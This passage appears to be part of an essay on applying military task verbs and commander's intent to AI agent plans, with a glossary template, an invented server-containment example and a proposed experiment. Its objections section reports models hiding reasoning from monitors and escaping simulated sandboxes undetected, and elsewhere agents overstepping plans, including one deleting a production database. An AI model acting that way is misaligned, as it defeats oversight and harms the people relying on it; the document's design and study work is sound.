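The models were thus fairly good at repeating what the higher commander wanted and had forbidden, but much worse at working out what the unit had to do about it. They likewise did worse as the requirements got harder, meeting 58% of those whose answer was in a single document, 49% of those that combined several facts, and 33% of those that called for a judgment no document contained. About 60% of the failures were omissions, so a commander reading such an analysis would find few sentences to object to and might not notice what was missing.

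The main score also weights the items by importance. It adds the points for requirements met, subtracts the points for mistakes made, and divides by the points available. Suppose three requirements are worth 9, 5 and 2 points, and one mistake loses 9. An analysis that misses only the 2-point requirement scores 14/16, or 0.88. One that meets all three but makes the mistake scores (16 − 9)/16, or 0.44. This scoring suits military planning, where a confident error can do more harm than a gap. Muse Spark scored 0.57, and every model made between three and five of the listed mistakes per analysis. A typical mistake was treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

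Another model, GPT-5.6, did the marking. Four trained planners also marked a sample of 190 items, and GPT-5.6 agreed with their majority view, where they had one, 78% of the time. The planners agreed with each other only moderately, so the marking is about as reliable as a human panel's. The study did not include an analysis by a human staff, which would have taken a planning team a week or more for each crisis. It is therefore not known whether a good staff would score higher than 62%. The word limit also lowered the models' scores. GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 0.08 without it, so some of the omissions were due to lack of space.

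Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off nine of its 50 analyses mid-sentence, including all of those for one crisis. A staff that relied on the model would have had to analyze that crisis itself, with less time left.

MA-Bench stops before anyone writes a course of action, so it can't show whether experts would accept a model's plan. The simulated battles of COA-GPT and the side-by-side texts of Hans and colleagues didn't give an acceptance rate either. MA-Bench also doesn't test a model's choice between two task verbs, or its response to a changed situation, which Shattuck tested in company commanders.

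It does test whether a model can tell a current task from one that must wait. In one crisis, American forces must protect Cuban civilians and prepare plans for regime change, to be carried out only if ordered. Mixing the two would give the other side proof of an invasion. A good analysis has to point out this tension, although the experts rated this point as a judgment that no document spells out.

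Another requirement in the same crisis is to explain how protecting the civilians would weaken the regime's hold on power. Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses in one section and recommended publishing evidence of the killings in another, but it never explained how protecting the civilians would affect those weaknesses, which an officer would call a failure of nesting.

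## Writing a verb glossary and purpose lines for an AI agent's plan

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly picks an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and sees the result before picking the next one. Sometimes three parties share the work. A planner, usually a model, proposes a plan in ordinary words. A judge, either a person or another model, approves or rejects it. An executor then turns each step into actions. In *Plover* (2026), for example, people can see and correct the plan while a separate executor clicks and types. The executor in *RunAgent* (2026) works through a natural-language plan one step at a time and writes code for some steps.

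The judge approves the wording of a step, but the executor decides what it means in practice. Suppose a step is "tidy up the customer database". The judge approves it, assuming it means removing duplicate addresses. The executor takes it to mean removing inactive customers, and deletes everyone who hasn't ordered for two years. The two officers at the mountain pass in California also understood "clear" differently.

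Executors also take actions that the plan doesn't mention. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) includes a run in which a simulated household agent planned to carry two pillows to a sofa, one at a time. On its first visit to the armchair it tried to take both, and later had to go back for the second. The study's checker accepts extra actions as long as the planned ones happen in the right order. That is reasonable for a household task like this one, but on a company's servers an extra action could do damage.

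The planner, judge and executor would share a verb glossary, a list of action verbs with one agreed definition each. The planner would choose a verb, fill in the details its entry requires and add a purpose. The judge would read the entry to see what the executor could do under it, and reject the step if any of those actions were unacceptable. The executor would choose among the actions that fit both the entry and the purpose, and stop if there were none.

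### What goes into an entry

In the U.S. Army's *Tactical Mission Tasks* (2013), the "what" of a mission statement is an effect that someone can normally measure, and its definition differs from the one in a dictionary. An entry for an AI agent can start the same way, with a result that somebody could check. The other fields in this template also come from military practice:

| Field | What the writer puts there | Military counterpart |
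|---|---|---|
| Result | What must be true when the step is complete | A secured bridge is safe from damage and direct fire |
| Leave untouched | What the executor may not change on the way | The no-fire area around the church |
| Nearest other verb | The verb that people would most easily confuse with this one, and the difference | A blocked enemy can still move; a fixed one can't |
| Slots | Details the planner must supply | How long to secure the bridge |
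| Exceptions | Who can permit a departure from the entry | The headquarters that set the no-fire area |
| Report | What the executor must tell the judge, and when | Every enemy force the unit bypasses |

Armies keep several of these fields outside the definition. Control measures, for instance, usually specify what to leave untouched. Officers can combine this information because they share years of training, but an executor may have only its prompt, so it makes sense to keep everything in one entry. The entries will be longer than the Army's definitions, but length matters less for a model than for a lieutenant who has to memorize them.

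Software can check some fields before the judge sees the plan. The slots work like verb frames, so a program can reject a step that leaves one blank. *When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for prompts in general, with a controlled language, a tool that translates ordinary English into it, and a linter, which flags errors in a prompt before anyone runs it.

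The result field is the hardest to write. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes that an agent should hand over a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective or would take too many resources to check, the agent splits the task into smaller ones until each can be checked. This works for "every test passes" but less well for "the customer is satisfied", which a program can't confirm however finely the task is split.

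### Purpose lines and the plan's intent

Each step also needs a purpose line, beginning "in order to", and the whole plan needs one statement of intent. As in a military order, the purpose line should name a result beyond the step itself.

The agent instructions in *Use and Disuse* (2026) are a good model for purpose lines. Each purpose has a label, a reason and a completion condition, and smaller purposes nest inside larger ones. The condition must include a concrete point for success and another for giving up. A failed attempt reaches neither point, so the agent should look for another way to achieve the purpose. The company commander who looks for a ford after the bridge collapses reasons the same way. Military purpose lines don't normally include a point for giving up, but an agent that can retry thousands of times probably needs one.

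*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a record for the whole plan, with seven parts: goal, constraints, authority, policies, context, success criteria and timing. The record leaves out the method, as the U.S. Army's intent does. Nobody may alter the original record, and any later interpretation gets its own version number. This rule prevents a planner that can't reach the goal from quietly replacing it with one it can reach.

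Some military writers want to give agents commander's intent directly. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that the U.S. Defense Department should put agents under human commanders, whose orders would specify in advance when to abort and when to refer a decision upwards. Nichols, an Air Force cyber officer, runs dozens of agents at home as a hobby and reports learning by trial and error that they can receive intent, though nobody else audits the results. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, would build the commander's intent and limits into the AI system, so that they apply continuously, not only when a person steps in.

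The main objection is that an agent doesn't receive intent the way either proposal needs. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that a language model has to work out afresh what the commander meant, and that its memory of earlier tasks can change the answer. It concludes that this risk probably can't be mitigated for weapons. An unalterable record doesn't solve the problem, because it preserves the wording but not the interpretation. Human subordinates also reinterpret intent, as Shattuck's company commanders did, but an agent may do so at every step of a long plan. This is a good reason to ask the agent for a backbrief before it starts, and to keep the plan's intent from covering decisions that a person must make anyway.

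A written intent may help whoever judges an agent's actions more than it helps the agent carrying them out. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes a profile of each agent's purpose, built from the organization's policies, the agent's role and its developer's settings. The researchers tested how well agents' interactions could be sorted into four classes before anything ran. The average F1 score across the classes, which counts both missed cases and false alarms, was 45% with the raw information about the agent and 79% with the profile. The score for requests outside the agent's job rose from 8% to 76%. The profile didn't give the agent any extra authority, and a purpose line shouldn't either.

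### An invented example: the compromised server

Suppose an intruder has broken into the orders server of an online shop. According to the company's system map, card payments run on a different machine. The planner's first draft of one step is "contain the compromised server". The company's glossary has this entry:

| Field | Entry for "contain" |
|---|---|
| Result | The machine can exchange data only over connections that the step lists |
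| Leave untouched | Everything on the machine's disk, and the data on all other machines |
| Nearest other verb | "Remove", which means getting rid of the intruder's programs and access. A contained intruder may still be on the machine |
| Slots | The machine; any connections that may stay open; the time or event that ends the step |
| Exceptions | The security manager on duty |
| Report | When containment starts, which connections are open, and anything that has stopped working |

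With the slots filled in and a purpose added, the step becomes:

> Contain the orders server until the investigators release it, with only their connection left open, in order to preserve evidence while payments continue.

The plan's intent is to find out what the intruder took, without closing the shop. At the end, the intruder should have no access to any company machine, the investigators should have a full record of the break-in, and customers should be able to pay.

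The table below lists ten things the executor might do, each as its whole way of carrying out the step:

| Action | Ordinary "contain" | Glossary entry | Entry and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block outbound traffic to the intruder's internet address | Yes | No: the intruder can use another address | No |
| Block all outbound internet traffic | Yes | No: other company machines are still in reach | No |
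| Disable the administrator account that the intruder stole | Yes | No: the intruder's program is still connected | No |
| Copy the disk and memory for the investigators | No: it holds nothing back | No | No |
| Cut every connection except the investigators' | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Move the server to a closed network with the investigators' machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pause the server and save its memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
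| Cut the server's power | Yes | Yes | No: whatever was in memory is lost |
| Delete the intruder's program | Yes | No: it changes the disk | No |
| Wipe the machine and reinstall everything | Yes | No: it erases the disk | No |
| **Actions left** | **9** | **4** | **3** |

Nine is a generous count for the ordinary verb. A strict reader would probably reject deleting and wiping, which leaves seven. But an executor in a hurry could defend wiping a server, because a wiped server can't spread an intrusion.

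The entry rules out deleting and wiping because they go beyond containment, and three other actions because they fall short of it. Without the entry, an executor that had blocked a single internet address could truthfully report the server "contained" in the ordinary sense of the word, and the judge would have no reason to ask further. Copying the disk and memory would serve the purpose well, but it isn't containment, so the planner has to make it a separate step.

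#### When isolating the server would stop payments

Just before cutting the connections, the executor checks what else uses the orders server. It finds that the payment server fetches every order's total from it, a link missing from the system map. All three remaining actions would therefore stop payments, so the count falls from three to zero.

Until now the words "while payments continue" had ruled nothing out. Without them, the executor would have cut the connections, which satisfies the definition exactly but would have stopped the shop from taking money. The words let the executor see that it should hold off, and that it would help to start a clean copy of the order service on another machine, switch the payment server over and then contain the old server. But nobody has approved starting a new service, and "contain" doesn't cover it, so the planner has to propose this as a new step.

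Suppose the clean copy takes 25 minutes to start. The company can contain the server at once and take no payments until the copy is ready, or it can leave the connection to the payment server open until then and risk the intruder using it to reach customers' card numbers. The executor can't use the purpose to choose, because the purpose includes evidence and payments without ranking them and doesn't mention card numbers. The security manager has to decide, since the company would be responsible for either loss.

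*Designing for Doubt* (2026) usefully names situations where an agent should stop. In a specification gap, the agent lacks information it needs to act validly. In a verification gap, it can't confirm something about the current state, so it runs one limited check and then either proceeds or asks. In an authority gap, its next action would commit the user to something they haven't clearly approved. The executor closed a verification gap when it checked what else used the server. Treating the step as complete with the payment connection open would be an authority gap, because the judge approved only the investigators' connection.

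The executor also needs to know what to do until the manager replies. It could cut every connection except the investigators' and the one that payments need. The judge has approved all of those cuts, and the payment connection was already open. This seems better than doing nothing, unless the intruder notices and starts deleting files. Whoever writes the entry should decide in advance which to do, and the executor must report that the server isn't yet contained.

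A better intent statement could have saved some of the manager's time. NATO commanders state which risks they accept, and the plan could do the same: "We accept up to ten minutes without payments, but no risk to card numbers." That would rule out leaving the connection open. If the clean copy took five minutes and the judge had approved starting it, the executor could cut the connections without asking. At 25 minutes, it would still have to ask. Similarly, Tomašev and colleagues would let an agent reassign a failed task automatically if its effects can be undone, but require it to stop or call a person if the task is critical and its effects can't be undone. Here, the company can restore a connection in seconds but can't recover stolen card numbers.

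### How security guidance uses "contain"

The company's security staff probably learned the word from guidance by the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines containment as "preventing the expansion of an incident". Its examples include quarantining malicious software and moving a compromised machine to an isolated network. Deleting malicious software and disabling breached accounts count as "eradication", which may follow containment. The invented entry separates "contain" from "remove" in the same way.

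However, NIST applies "contain" to an incident, while the entry applies it to a machine. If the intruder has already reached a second server, the executor can contain the first as the entry requires while the incident keeps expanding. An experienced responder would look for other affected machines, but an executor following the entry might not. The plan therefore needs a separate step for that search. A narrower name for the entry, such as "isolate", might also be safer, so that staff don't read NIST's meaning into it. Austria's soldiers faced the same danger when *gewinnen* kept its spelling but changed its meaning.

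NIST's definition also doesn't require the responder to leave the disk alone. The guidance covers evidence separately and leaves much of it to each organization's procedures. One of its examples of containment is halting an infected container, which is a packaged program that runs apart from others on the same machine. Halting it could lose whatever was in memory. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that every response strategy involves trade-offs, for instance between returning to normal quickly and investigating thoroughly. They want organizations to prepare criteria for choosing, including whether a measure should be an emergency workaround lasting hours, a temporary one lasting up to two weeks, or a permanent solution. The purpose line makes one of these choices for a single step.

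Machines already exchange orders that use the verb "contain" in OpenC2, a language for commanding cyber-defence tools. The May 2024 draft of its second version, from the standards body OASIS, defines "contain" as isolating something, such as a file or a running program, so that it can't reach or change anything else. Every command must have an action and a target, but start and end times are optional. If the sender gives neither time, the command takes effect immediately and never ends. The U.S. Army, by contrast, expects its commanders to state how long to secure a place.

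An OpenC2 command has no field for a purpose, only an optional comment for human readers. The receiving tool's standard responses include success, refusal to authorize the command and inability to carry it out. None covers a command that the tool could carry out but that would defeat the command's purpose, as in the payments example. This fits the language's design, which assumes that someone has already decided to act and that the action is justified. An agent's executor needs the missing response because it may be the first to discover that the decision was wrong.

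### One word, one meaning

Aircraft mechanics have worked with a controlled vocabulary, Simplified Technical English (ASD-STE100), for about forty years. It belongs to ASD, the European aerospace and defence industry association. Airlines asked for it because most were based in countries where English was not the main language, and their mechanics could misread maintenance manuals. Like an executor, a mechanic has to act on instructions from a writer who isn't there to explain them.

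The standard has 53 writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words, each generally with one meaning and one part of speech. Writers use "start", not "begin", "commence" or "initiate". As ASD explains, "to fall" means to move down by the force of gravity, so a writer can't use it for a pressure that decreases. Aviation authorities in Europe, the United States and China require the standard in official directives. This is good evidence that people can work with such a rule, but it doesn't show how many accidents the standard has prevented.

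The dictionary also lists about 1,200 words that writers may not use, with suggested alternatives. The Army's task verbs come with no such list, so a drafter gets no warning against writing "hold the bridge". A list like this would be easy to add for an agent. The company could mark "quarantine", "lock down" and "deal with" as unapproved and suggest "contain" or "remove" instead. Software could then flag an ambiguous verb before the judge had to interpret it.

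A single meaning is often enough in a maintenance manual, because the mechanic usually has one part to work on and a fixed procedure to follow. It wouldn't have been enough in the server example, where the sense of "contain" was clear but nine actions still fitted it.

### How many verbs, and who may add one

Researchers and standards bodies have chosen verb lists of very different lengths. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) uses six types of action, such as read, write and execute, to compare what agents planned, did and reported. Six may be enough for that comparison, but a judge couldn't use them to approve a plan, because blocking one internet address and wiping the whole server would probably both count as "execute".

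*EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a glossary with purpose lines. Its coding agent can't run a shell command without declaring one of seven types and giving a reason of at least 20 characters. Three types are for commands that change nothing: collecting information, testing a hypothesis and verifying finished work. The other four are setting up, making a lasting change, reverting a change and cleaning up temporary files. The surrounding software then compares the files before and after, and records a contradiction if, for example, a command declared as read-only changed a file.

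The agent in this system writes its reasons as it goes, so they explain its actions but don't limit them in advance. In the server example, the judge approves the purpose before the executor starts. The seven types also describe the kind of act, not the result, so cutting one connection and cutting all of them would get the same label.

In 400 completed runs recorded by Bobadilla and colleagues, the agents declared 96% of their shell commands read-only. Only about 30% of all their actions, including file edits, changed anything. A company could therefore use one or two broad verbs for reading in its agent's glossary and put its effort into defining the verbs that change things. Reading still needs limits where the data is confidential.

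Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* that websites should offer agents defined verbs such as "add to cart", each with fixed inputs and outputs. In one example, a user wants hotels in Anchorage ranked by their total distance to several museums. An agent that clicked through a map site joined the museums into a single route and used the length of that route, so it answered a different question even though every click worked. An agent given a verb that returns the distance between two places wrote a short program that added up the right distances. Jiang and colleagues tested more than a hundred tasks with such verbs and completed them all, but they chose two for the comparison with clicking, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

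They treat the size of a verb as an open problem. If a shop offers only "buy", an agent can't compare products before paying. If it offers a verb for every click, the plan becomes as long and fragile as before. A glossary that a judge will use needs two verbs wherever the judge might approve one part of an action and refuse the other. "Search" and "pay" clearly need to be separate. "Pause the server" and "cut its power" need to be separate only if someone cares about what is in the server's memory, so a bakery's glossary might not separate them.

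No list of verbs will cover every step. OASIS forbids adding to OpenC2's 20 actions but lets others add targets, such as a new kind of firewall rule. ASD doesn't let companies add to its general vocabulary, but they can add technical verbs under its rules. Jiang and colleagues argue that even unusual requests often break down into common operations, and would let agents go back to clicking for those that don't.

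The planner in particular should not be able to change an agent's glossary, because redefining "contain" in the middle of a plan would change what the judge had approved. If no entry fits, the planner can propose a plain English verb with a definition, as the Marine staff trainers recommended for orders, and the judge can approve the definition for that plan only. The team that deals with a verb's consequences should maintain its entry, so the security team would own "contain" and the finance team "refund". The U.S. Army similarly makes one publication responsible for each term. The plan should also record the glossary's version, because definitions will change. ASD updated 555 dictionary entries in its January 2025 issue alone.

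### Whether permissions should enforce the words

A definition in a prompt protects the server only if the executor follows it. The company can also use technical permissions, which work whether or not the executor understands its instructions. Tomašev and colleagues recommend limiting an agent to specific operations, such as reading certain rows of a database, rather than granting or refusing access to the whole database. For risky work, the permission should last only as long as the task. An agent that delegates part of its task should pass on only the access that part requires.

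For the orders server, the company could let the executor change network connections and pause the machine, but not delete files, wipe the disk or cut the power. This would block every action in the table that does too much, but it would also cause delays in an emergency. If a program were encrypting the shop's files and the executor couldn't pause the machine, cutting the power might be the best option, and someone would have to be awake to allow it.

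Permissions can't ensure that an executor does enough. An executor that blocks only one internet address stays within its permissions, but the server is still not contained. To catch this, a separate program could try to connect from the server to other machines once the executor reports that it has finished.

Permissions also stay the same when the facts change. After the executor found the link to the payment server, it was still allowed to cut every connection, and only the purpose line gave it a reason not to.

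## Testing whether the glossary and purpose bind the agent

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a verb glossary and a purpose line keep an AI agent doing what the person who approved its plan intended. Shattuck's study of battalion and company commanders is a good model for such a test because the battalion commanders had to state their expectations first.

### The design

An approver reads a briefing on the company and a plan of about ten steps, and approves the plan. Researchers then write two surprises for one of the steps. In the first, something blocks the step, but the agent could still achieve the step's purpose. In the second, the step finishes early and the agent must decide what to do next. The approver writes down the expected response to each surprise, including anything the agent must not do. The agent then carries out the plan on a copy of the company's systems,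 with a fresh run for each surprise. A second judge, who doesn't know which version of the plan the agent had, scores whether the agent's response matches what the approver wrote.

In the server example, the first surprise could be the payment server's unmapped link to the orders server. The second could be that the executor contains the orders server in two minutes and finds that the intruder has also logged in to the stock server. One approver might expect the executor to report this and wait, while another might expect it to contain the stock server too.

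All four arms use the same step: "Contain the orders server until the investigators release it, with only their connection left open." The first arm adds nothing, the second adds the glossary entry for "contain", the third adds the purpose line, and the fourth adds both. Every arm specifies the same machine, end point and open connection, so that the glossary arms don't also benefit from extra facts. The approver reads the same version as the agent, because a glossary is also meant to help the approver predict what the agent will do.

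Shattuck's officers only had to say what they would do, but a test of an agent should require it to act, because it may not act on a problem it can identify. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites one study in which models often flagged an ambiguity when asked but otherwise answered directly, and another in which agents named a risk and often acted anyway.

The judge should also record how the agent dealt with the gap in its instructions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a paper on research agents, has three useful categories: the agent asked a question, stated an assumption and went on, or showed no sign of noticing. Some of the surprises must be ones where the approver expects the agent to act, because otherwise an agent that always stopped to ask would get a perfect score.

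### How many episodes

Shattuck's strict count was a match in 34% of episodes. Suppose the plain-verb arm does about as well as the officers, and the glossary and purpose together raise the rate to 60%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of episodes needed in each arm:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.34, p₂ is 0.60 and p̄ is their average, 0.47. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm, counting differences in either direction, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is 3.83 / 0.0676, or about 57 episodes in each arm, compared with 32 in total in Shattuck.

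Less convenient assumptions raise the number:

| Assumption | Episodes in each arm |
|---|---|
| 34% against 60%, with independent episodes and a perfect judge | 57 |
| The same, but each approver supplies four episodes to the arm, with a correlation of 0.1 | 75 |
| The same as the first row, but comparing all six pairs of arms and allowing for the extra chances of a false alarm | 88 |
| The same as the first row, but the judge gets one score in five wrong | 160 |
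| 50% against 60% | 388 |

If 19 approvers each took two plans in every arm, with two surprises per plan, each arm would have 76 episodes. That is enough for the second row and manageable for the approvers. It would show whether the full package beats plain verbs, but probably not how much the glossary adds once there is a purpose line, because that difference could easily be as small as the one in the last row.

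If the judge gets one score in five wrong in either direction, true rates of 34% and 60% look like 40% and 56%, so the difference shrinks from 26 percentage points to 16. That error rate is realistic, since MA-Bench's marking model disagreed with the planners' majority about that often.

### Keeping to a given definition

A glossary can only work if the model follows definitions that differ from ordinary usage. Wu and Xiao (2026) tested this in *When Local Definitions Are Missing* with 1,244 questions whose prompts gave a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95% and the cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63%. The strongest models therefore almost always follow a one-line redefinition.

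Real documents were harder. In one contract, "Trademarks" meant only the names in an attached list, and another clause required a distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. Without the definition, a model wrongly answered that the distributor had to report a similar name that wasn't on the list. Across 1,500 contract questions, adding the definition raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy from 79% to 84%. It corrected 163 of 320 wrong answers but turned 83 right ones wrong. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, which may explain some failures. Some questions were also faulty. One of the researchers checked 27, chosen mostly because two models had disagreed about them, and rejected 14.

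The results without a definition show the risk of keeping the glossary in a separate file. On questions about an invented vocabulary, GPT-6 Astra got 36.5% wrong when a familiar word had a new meaning, 12.7% when the word was made up and so looked unfamiliar, and 4.2% when the word had its usual meaning. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, gave the same wrong answer in all ten repeat attempts on 93 of the 229 questions it had first got wrong, and its stated confidence was little help in spotting the errors. Asking it to explain the term from its own knowledge raised its accuracy only from 70% to 71%, while giving it the source definition raised it to 97%. Software that searched the contracts for relevant passages included the definition only 29% to 44% of the time. The executor should therefore get the whole glossary entry with each step instead of having to look it up.

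A definition in the prompt can also have less effect as the text continues. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) used 870 word pairs to test this. They told a small open model to read one word as another, then added one sentence before a gap for the model to fill. After an instruction that "letter" meant mouse, the model's average chance of completing a sentence about a cat's prey with "letter" rose from 0% to 59%. Adding one ordinary sentence about a mouse reversed this preference. Using the redefined word in its old sense weakened the new meaning but didn't reverse it.

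This was a test of one model with 14 billion parameters, far from the current best, and its task was filling gaps rather than running servers. But an incident log may use "contained" loosely dozens of times. The proposed test should include such logs, because a definition that works only in a clean prompt would be little use during a break-in.

### Unclear instructions

The nearest evidence on what agents do comes from Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. They built 69 server and software maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old code branch or restarting a test service, and wrote 32 versions of each instruction. The versions differed only in how clearly they stated the intended action, how precisely they named the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. A program then checked what the agent had changed, so the main results didn't depend on a judge's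 opinion.

Five combinations of model and agent software each received all 2,208 instructions. They acted on the wrong object or did more than necessary in 27% to 46% of all runs, and in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted at all.

| Among runs in which the agent acted | Clearest version: did only the right thing | Vaguest version: did only the right thing |
|---|---|---|
| Intended action | 51% | 29% |
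| Target | 68% | 9% |

Each row averages over the other kinds of vagueness, so even the clearest instructions in a row have modest scores. None of the combinations used one of the strongest models of late 2026, and no one confirmed the agents' actions. The experiment had no glossary or purpose lines, and its scale for the intended action mixed the wording of the task with hints about the setting. It still shows that an agent often guesses when its instructions leave something open.

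Whether agents ask questions depends partly on the software that runs them. The same model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked a question in 32% of runs with its maker's software and 10.5% with another program. All four arms of the proposed test should therefore use the same software, and it should give agents an easy way to ask. *LHAW* (2026), which removes information from long tasks, gives its agents a tool for asking the user and measures the improvement per question. The same measure would show whether a purpose line leads to better questions or just more of them.

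### Judges reading the same specification

The approver and the second judge also have to agree on what the glossary requires. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models the whole of OpenAI's model spec, a long public document on how the company's models should behave, and had them judge the same 5,000 responses against it. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48% of the responses, o3 with 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 37%.

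Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. Claude and o3 would have agreed about half the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42 for all three judges. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. The answer left out both topics but contained nothing false about them. Claude judged that the omission broke the accuracy requirement, but o3 accepted the answer.

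The researchers wrote questions to set one value against another, and the spec consists largely of broad principles. Judges should agree more often on whether a server can still exchange data with other machines. They may disagree on whether an action "preserves evidence", so the purpose line will probably be harder to score.

Disagreement between models can also help find bad entries. When Zhang and colleagues sampled questions on which OpenAI's five models gave very different answers, all five answers failed the majority's check 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where the answers were similar. Many of these failures came from contradictions or unclear wording in the spec. A company could give several models a draft entry and a list of possible actions, then rewrite the entry wherever they disagreed about which actions it allowed. This would take an afternoon and makes sense to do before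 the main test.

### Plans and actions

An agent can understand a plan and still not follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* covers three models on four sets of tasks. With ordinary agent software, the agents carried out every step of their plans in order in 12% to 45% of runs on three sets and 42% to 68% on the fourth, which involved using websites. They followed longer plans less often. On household tasks, one model followed half of its four- or five-step plans but only 5% of those with six or seven steps. Software that enforced the plan's structure raised the success rate on household tasks from 48% to 92%.

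*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which four older models repaired software. The standard plan was to find the fault, reproduce it, patch it and test the patch. The paper scored compliance as the cube root of three fractions multiplied together: the share of planned phases the agent carried out, the share in the right order, and a penalty for extra kinds of activity. An agent that found the fault, patched it and stopped would score (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.63.

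The agents often followed habits from training instead of the plan. When the plan put patching before reproducing the fault, one model kept reproducing the fault first. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and led to more successful repairs, so repeating the glossary entry and purpose line may help too.

But a compliance score doesn't distinguish between sensible and careless departures. Some agents with a plan wrote a faulty test when trying to reproduce a problem and got stuck on it, whereas the same model without a plan skipped that phase and fixed the software. The proposed test can make the distinction because the approver has already said what a sensible response would be.

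### Objections

#### Officers have training and a career to lose

Officers spend years learning the same vocabulary, and they answer for what they do. An agent's lack of this training matters less for the definitions, because a model can reread an entry at every step and the best models follow it almost every time. Even with training, the officers Shattuck studied didn't agree reliably. But officers also learn things that no glossary contains, such as when a delay is worse than a mistake, and an agent may have learned its habits in settings with different priorities.

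The lack of personal consequences is harder to answer. Most officers would presumably hesitate to risk damage they couldn't undo. The agents tested by Ji and colleagues acted in 65.5% of runs where a mistake would stay contained and in 64% where it would spread. A company can't count on an agent to become more careful as the stakes rise, so it has to rely on permissions for the most damaging actions. The person who approved the plan still has to answer for it and needs to know what the words allow.

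#### A purpose can justify too much

The company commander at the fallen bridge abandons the task and heads for the ford to fulfill the order's purpose. An agent told to keep payments running might reason the same way and start a new payment service that nobody approved.

This is why the executor may choose only actions that fit both the glossary entry and the purpose, and must ask if there are none. The drawback is that the agent will sometimes wait for an answer when an officer would have acted and saved the situation.

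It is unclear whether agents would obey this rule. In every arm, the researchers should count unapproved actions separately from matches. If the purpose line raises the match rate but also leads to more unapproved actions, a company should hesitate to use it without strict permissions.

#### The stated purpose may not be the real one

An agent that writes its own purpose lines may write what the approver wants to read. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has found that this is getting harder to check because several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

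One reason is that models need to write down less of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute didn't measure how often models do this in ordinary use. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect written reasoning to become a less reliable guide as models grow more capable.

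A purpose line can still be useful if nobody treats it as evidence of the agent's motives. The approver can write or at least edit it, and the judge can then compare it with what the agent did. An executor that stops payments has violated "while payments continue", whatever its reasons.

Researchers can also change the purpose to test whether it affects the agent's choices. The glossary entry for "contain" allows cutting the server's power, which would be wrong if the purpose is to preserve evidence but acceptable if it is only to protect card numbers. If the agent cuts the power equally often under both purposes, the purpose isn't influencing that choice, even if the agent quotes it.

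Checking actions has limits too. In the weakest of the institute's simulated sandboxes (closed environments meant to restrict an agent), a monitor could see the agent's actions but not its reasoning. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, against less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. A company would probably detect an executor that contains the wrong server, but it should be less confident about detecting one that is trying to hide something.

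#### The vagueness moves to the other words

A planner restricted to approved verbs can still write "contain the affected machines promptly". The verb has a definition, but the executor has to guess which machines and how soon. Ji and colleagues found that a vague target did far more harm than a vague action, which suggests that this is a serious problem. They also recount a 2026 incident that a better definition of "delete" wouldn't have prevented, in which an agent, reportedly working on a test environment, deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS.

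The glossary's slots can deal with much of this. Software can look up the target and reject the step unless the name matches exactly one machine, and it can require a time instead of "promptly". If the plan includes searching for other affected machines, the approver should see the resulting list before approving any containment.

Naming a target exactly doesn't prevent an action from affecting other things. In the same experiment, agents did more than necessary in at most 38% of runs on tasks that changed a single object, such as a file or a branch. That rose to 60% for tasks involving deployment and network traffic, and 77% for tasks involving shared infrastructure, where one setting can affect many machines. For steps like these, the approver needs to know what else depends on the target, but in the server example even the company's own map didn't show this.
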